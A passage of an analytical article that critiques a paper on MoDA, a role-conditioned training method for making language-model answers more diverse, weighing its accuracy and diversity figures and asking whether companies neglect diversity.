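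Variety rose in all six rows, but quality rose in only one. Quality fell slightly for hypotheses and research ideas, and by almost a third for creative requests with reasoning on, where the effective number nearly tripled.

The paper's claim to improve quality and diversity together rests mainly on a different comparison, between the diversity of answers to Infinity-Chat requests with roles on and accuracy on seven general tests with roles off. With reasoning off, the effective number of answers rose from 1.83 to 4.40 and average accuracy rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent. But the accuracy figure doesn't apply to the varied answers, because the model gave those only when it had a role.

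Two tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, account for more than four-fifths of the gain in accuracy. The TruthfulQA score rose from 22.2 to 57.9 per cent, but the original model scored 64.9 when it could reason first. Training may therefore have changed how the model answers such questions more than what it knows. When the model could reason first, training raised average accuracy by only one point, and the score for school mathematics fell from 90.3 to 83.9.

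The largest gains in diversity are also open to some doubt. With reasoning on, repeated answers to the same Infinity-Chat request had an average embedding distance of 0.909. In Qiu and colleagues' study, pairs of answers drawn at random from all questions averaged 0.90. The two studies used different requests and perhaps different embedding models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But answers that far apart may not all address the request, and the paper reporting the 0.909 figure gives no separate quality score for them. The training also rewarded embedding distance, so measuring diversity that way favors the trained model.

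In tests of simpler rewards, rewarding only quality made the model's answers less varied than those of the original model with the same roles. Rewarding only diversity produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the roles. A developer who pursues either goal alone therefore sacrifices the other. The quality threshold avoids part of that loss, at least on some tasks.

MoDA is designed to produce varied answers only when someone supplies a role. People who ask one ordinary question would get no extra variety unless the developer assigned roles behind the scenes, for instance at random for each request. In the MoDA experiments, quality also sometimes dropped without the penalty for mixing languages. This gives some support to Karpathy's worry that pushing for entropy would make a model drift into rare words or a language of its own.

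### Evidence of motives

How votes and rewards work is documented, and anyone can check which measurements a company publishes. The claim that these things led a particular company to neglect diversity is an inference. The same documents might come from a company that never measured diversity, one that measured it privately and accepted the loss, or one that tried a method like MoDA and found that it reduced quality too much.

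Wright and colleagues found that many newer models make more varied factual claims than older ones. This is some evidence that developers don't neglect diversity completely, although better base models could also explain it.

Companies' internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. They would show whether anyone compared candidate models for diversity before a release, and whether a company ever rejected the highest-scoring candidate because its answers were too repetitive.
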